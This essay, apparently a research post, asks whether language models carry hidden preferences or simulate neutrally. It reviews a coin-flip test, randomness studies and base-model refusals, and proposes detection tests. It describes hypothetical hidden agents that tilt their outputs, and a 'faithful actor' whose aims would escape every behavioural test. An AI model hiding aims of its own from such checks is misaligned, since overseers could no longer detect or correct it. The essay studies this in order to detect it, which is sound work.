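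The fictional dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is about whether a model is comparable to an actress. Simplicia finds the comparison unconvincing, while Doomimir repeats that someone can predict the conversation in a bar and stay sober. He is right that a predictor needn't resemble the people it predicts, but it doesn't follow that the predictor has aims of its own. A real actress has a life outside the theatre, and the comparison assumes that a model has something equivalent. An advocate of the simulator view can accept the bar example and still deny that there is an actor behind the model's characters.

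### What the two views predict

The actress argument assumes that the model predicts accurately. An actress who plays every drunk in the bar faithfully will shout as often, and be generous as often, as the drunks are. A base model that worked like this would have a slope of 1 and a tilt of 0, as a neutral simulator would. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model trained only on people's kind words might express beautiful sentiments, and that this would still be a performance. Measuring how often a model writes kindly therefore can't show whether it is an actress or a neutral simulator.

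The two views lead to different predictions only if the hidden agent lets its own aims affect the text. Marks and colleagues illustrate this with what they call an unfaithful actor, who plays Hamlet but has the prince demand higher pay for actors. If he did the same in every role, such demands would also appear in his Macbeth and his weather forecasts, more often than in the scripts. A simple preference would likewise shift the model's text in the same direction across contexts.

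The tilt could concern almost anything. If a model contains a hidden agent with alien aims, there is no particular reason to expect that agent to favour cruelty, and its aims might concern something nobody has thought to count. A tilt of zero for harm would therefore rule out a preference for or against harm, but not preferences about other things.

Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which the model simulates a whole story with a direction, such as the gradual corruption of a helpful character. A base model could write such stories and still be neutral, as with Nardo's heroes who turn villain.

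### The coin-flip test

Most comparisons in this field require a training-data frequency, which is hard to measure. Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by using a coin toss, which has known odds. They wrote a message in which a person says the toss will decide which of two tasks to do. In one version, heads means calculating the chance that two dice add up to seven, and tails means writing a program to work out how much poison would do the most harm in a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the person reports the result, and the model continues it.

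Anthropic had already found that its post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes the dice task and dislikes the poison task. When the model continued this message, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, which is odds of 88 to 1. If the right odds are even, this is a tilt of about 4.5, far larger than any in the earlier comparisons of base models with their data.

The researchers then paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked ones and used every pair twice, once with the liked task on heads and once with it on tails. On these 50 inputs, the post-trained model gave the liked outcome a much higher probability than the disliked one. The base model that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was built from typically gave each outcome about 50%.

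Hardly any document mentions tossing a coin to choose between dice and poison, so no corpus could supply a useful count for this test. The test relies on the coin's symmetry instead. What people have staked on a fair coin doesn't affect how it lands, so in honest reports of coin tosses the liked outcome should come up half the time.

The swap between heads and tails also removes any habit of writing one word more than the other. Let h be the model's general lean towards "heads" in log-odds, and t its tilt towards the liked outcome. The log-odds of "heads" are h + t when heads leads to the liked task and h − t when it leads to the disliked one. If q₁ and q₂ are the two probabilities of "heads", then

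t = (logit(q₁) − logit(q₂)) / 2

A model that wrote "heads" 71.1% of the time in the first case and 47.5% in the second would have a tilt of 0.5 and a habit of 0.4. It would look almost perfectly balanced to someone who saw only the second case.

The test has another advantage over counts of toxic text. "Heads" and "tails" are equally harmless words, so avoiding unpleasant language would not make a model favor either one. Any tilt has to come from the outcomes the words lead to.

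### How much the coin can show

Although it has several limits, the base model's result is the most direct evidence against a preference of the model itself, because the same test detected a very large preference after post-training.

Symmetry gives the right rate for honest reports, but a training corpus also contains fiction, where the writer chooses how the coin lands. Suppose that 10% of texts resembling the test message are stories, and that the dangerous outcome comes up in 80% of those stories because it is more exciting. The liked outcome would then occur in 47% of all such texts, so a neutral predictor would give it 47%, and a model at exactly 50% would have a small tilt of 0.12 towards the liked task. The true correction could be larger or smaller, and nobody has measured it.

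The published result of "about 50%" excludes a tilt anywhere near 4.5, but it is also too imprecise to rule out a small one. If the log-odds for single inputs varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, a tilt of 0.1 could easily go unnoticed, because the average over 50 inputs would have a standard error of at least 0.07, and probably more since the inputs reuse the same ten tasks.

Training also pushes against a preference more strongly on coin flips than on rare harms. A tilt of 0.5 in log-odds moves an outcome from 50% to 62% and raises the average loss by about 0.03, roughly seven times the increase from the same tilt when the outcome's rate in the data is 3%. A preference might therefore persist where harm is rare even if it is absent on coin flips.

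The bigger limitation is that the researchers took the list of liked and disliked tasks from the post-trained model, and a base model has no obvious reason to share those preferences. Perhaps the base model has preferences about how stories end or how long texts are, which a choice between dice and poison wouldn't reveal. The test also covers only one model, whose training data are secret.

A broader version wouldn't need a list of preferences in advance. A researcher could take ten varied outcomes, such as a rescue, a picnic, a flood and a betrayal, and let a coin decide between every pair. That makes 45 pairs and 90 inputs. If the model had a simple preference, the tilts would have to add up:

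t(A over C) = t(A over B) + t(B over C)

For example, a model that favoured a rescue over a picnic by 0.3, and a picnic over a flood by 0.4, should favour a rescue over a flood by 0.7. Chance associations between words would seldom add up this way. Fiction might produce the same pattern if writers rank endings consistently, so the researcher should also test settings where nobody expects drama, such as the minutes of a committee that breaks ties by coin toss.

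### Where the tuned model's tilt comes from

In the coin test, the post-trained model was continuing the user's message, although post-training had concentrated on the assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues found something similar when they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a numbered list that began as instructions for making anthrax. The text contained no assistant, yet the model changed the subject every time.

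They give several explanations. The model itself may have taken on the assistant's preferences, as the shoggoth view holds. It may have learned to predict a world in which things go the way the assistant would like. Or the assistant's traits may have spread to every other character the model writes, in which case the preference still belongs to a character. All of these are consistent with a tilt of 4.5, so even a large and reliable tilt would not show whether the model has an aim of its own.

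Outside such cases, post-trained models often behave like base models. When Marks and colleagues left out the usual chat formatting and asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats, it continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, as though the request were a line in a file. They regard this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, because they would expect an agent with steady aims to pursue those aims there too.

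### Random choices with nothing at stake

A coin test can detect a tilt only if the tilt is larger than the model's ordinary unevenness. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured that unevenness on choices with no moral content. They compared the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base models with four post-trained versions of each.

In the first test, each model gave 1,500 answers to a request for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The post-trained models strongly favoured 7, and the version post-trained by Meta, which also made the base model, picked it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common, and the answers departed from uniformity by more than chance would explain. The larger base model's answers were less uniform than the smaller one's.

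A neutral predictor could favor 7, because people often choose it when they make up a random number. Suppose that people say 7 a quarter of the time, a random number generator produces it one time in eleven, and the predictor assigns a 25% chance that the answer comes from a person. It would then write 7 about 13% of the time. Unequal frequencies are therefore compatible with neutral prediction, because the training data include people's made-up answers as well as the output of random processes. The same caution applies to the coin, where the difference is probably smaller because people often report real tosses.

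West and Potts also asked for sequences of ten numbers. A random sequence has about three repeated numbers on average. The base models also produced three repeats most often, whereas the post-trained models most often produced none, as people tend to do when they want a sequence to look random.

Finally, the models played rock-paper-scissors for 500 games of ten rounds each, with moves sampled at a temperature of 1 without truncation. Their opponent was a program that had access to the probabilities of the model's next move and played whatever would beat the most likely one. Perfectly random play would break even. The base model with 70 billion parameters lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and for Meta's post-trained version the gap was 50 points.

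In a typical round of rock, paper, scissors, the base models gave their most likely move a probability of about 50%, compared with 33% for random play, which is a shift of about 0.7 in log-odds. The favoured move may depend on earlier rounds, so the shift needn't reflect a lasting preference for one move. But it shows roughly how uneven a base model's choices can be when the outcome doesn't matter. A tilt of 0.5 in one coin message would mean very little, and only an average over many unrelated messages could separate it from this kind of noise.

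Post-training greatly increased the unevenness in West and Potts's single-number experiments and both of their games, and it introduced the tilt in the coin test. The two studies used different model families, which makes it more likely that strong leanings in an assistant come mainly from post-training.

### Refusals by base models

Base models' refusals seem to suggest that they do have preferences, since a model without any might be expected to continue a request for help with a crime by giving the instructions. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave three base models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a collection for testing assistants. They formatted each request as a conversation between a user and an assistant. On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their post-trained counterparts refused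 90% and 3%.

Kissane and colleagues always picked the model's most likely next token, so the 48% isn't a probability of refusal in the usual sense. Like a low temperature, this method favours answers with a standard wording. A model that gave "I'm sorry" a 20% chance and each of 40 helpful openings a 2% chance would refuse every time. The researchers also counted any answer that began with certain stock phrases as a refusal, which would include one saying that the model couldn't understand the question.

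Neither problem explains why harmful requests drew so many more refusals than harmless ones. The models clearly distinguish the two, but a predictor with no preference of its own should do so as well, because people are more willing to explain how to bake bread than how to make a bomb. Detecting a preference would require knowing how often people refuse such requests in the training text, and nobody has counted those refusals.

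Text written by AI assistants probably partly explains the refusals of two of the models, Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. Both came out after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals read like a chatbot's. Commenters on the post pointed out that the next version of Qwen was trained on instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Gemma 2's developers had filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data. Such a filter can raise the rate of refusals in the data if it removes conversations in which someone gives a dangerous answer and keeps those that end in a refusal.

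The third model, LLaMA 1, is harder to explain in this way. All of its web data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, yet it refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from its post-trained counterpart. A follow-up in the discussion adds Pythia, whose training data also predate ChatGPT. Pythia refused 13% of the harmful requests, though it often wrote nonsense. When the prompt began by describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers", Pythia refused all of them, often by claiming that it didn't understand or couldn't help.

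Base models can learn to refuse without any ChatGPT transcripts, since older text has plenty of people who say no, including shop assistants, librarians and forum moderators. Pythia's refusal rate rose from 13% to 100% when the introduction changed, which suggests that the rate depends on who the model takes the speaker to be. One reader expected a model to predict that a henchman would have far fewer scruples than an assistant. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, though it would be easy. If a base model playing a henchman refused to help with crimes much more often than henchmen do in its training text, that would be some evidence that the model itself has a preference.

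The coin test is also relevant to refusals. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave even odds to a poison program when it only had to write "heads" or "tails". If base models refused because they disliked harm, that dislike should have shifted the odds at least slightly. This is weak evidence, because the models are different and Marks and colleagues don't report whether theirs refuses. Measuring both behaviours in the same base model would be a more direct test.

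### What would count as a preference

A convincing case that the model itself has a preference would begin with a tilt toward harmful or prosocial continuations that recurs in unrelated contexts. The contexts should also have different narrators, because a tilt that disappears when the narrator changes reflects the narrator rather than the model.

If the model itself has a preference, the tilt in its continuations should follow outcomes rather than words. A researcher can test this with a prompt in which a harmless detail, such as a coin toss, the contents of a sealed envelope, a train's lateness or a stranger's name, determines whether a rescue or a murder follows. If the model favours whichever harmless word leads to the rescue, even after the researcher swaps the words, it can't be doing so to avoid unpleasant language. Marks and colleagues note that a simulator could have a simple content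 filter attached without becoming an agent. Such a filter would reduce the number of murders in the text but wouldn't affect which side the coin lands on.

The tilt should also stay the same when the data rate changes. In the proposed experiment with estate agents, models whose preference for lying amounts to a tilt of 0.5 should write agents who lie about 8% of the time at a data rate of 5%, and 15.5% of the time at a data rate of 10%. A preference has to come from training somehow, so it need not persist through every change to the corpus. But if the excess disappeared once the researchers rebalanced some other part of the data, that part probably caused it.

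Each of the ordinary causes of a tilt has its own signature:

| Cause of the apparent tilt | What makes it disappear |
|---|---|
| Filtered or repeated training text | A comparison with the text as the model met it |
| Low temperature or truncation | Sampling at a temperature of 1 from the full distribution |
| Drift | A look at the first token after a human-written opening |
| Classifier errors | Judgements by people who don't know which texts are human |
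| Habits of wording | A swap of the words that lead to each outcome |
| An inferred character | A change of speaker or narrator |

A learning error shared by models of one type could still pass most of these checks. If such models always gave slightly too much probability to rare events, they would produce both rare kindness and rare cruelty too often. Researchers should therefore include morally neutral outcomes that are equally rare, such as a character being left-handed. Kind or cruel outcomes would then count towards a preference only to the extent that the model's error on them differed from its error on the neutral ones.

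Researchers would also have to choose the property before looking at the results. If they tested a thousand properties, such as honesty, rain or the colour green, about 50 would pass at the usual 5% level by chance. A search this wide makes sense if the model's hidden aims could be alien, but any property it finds needs a second test on new texts.

No published result on a base model meets these standards. The coin test comes closest to the right design, and it showed no clear preference.

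### An agent that always predicts faithfully

None of these tests, however improved, could detect an agent inside the model that has strong wishes about the world but always predicts as accurately as it can. Marks and colleagues would call it a faithful actor. Its probabilities after every opening are the same as a neutral simulator's, so any set of continuations, however large, is equally likely under either hypothesis.

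Continuation rates can rule out only preferences that affect the output, but for many purposes those are the ones that matter. A preference that never changes the output makes no difference to anyone who reads or uses the text. Evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal activations.

An agent that matches the data in every test but departs from them after some rare opening would be a more serious difficulty. If researchers test n randomly chosen openings, using a method that would detect any departure, and find none, they can be 95% confident that the model departs from the data after fewer than about 3/n of such openings. With 10,000 openings the limit is about 0.03%, so a model that continued a million such openings a day could still depart from the data in up to about 300 of them.

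That limit holds only for openings like the ones tested. Departures from the data rate raise the loss on text that resembles the corpus, so next-token training would tend to remove them there. Any that remain are most likely to appear on text unlike anything in the corpus. Those openings have no data rate to compare with, so researchers would have to rely on symmetry, as in the coin test.
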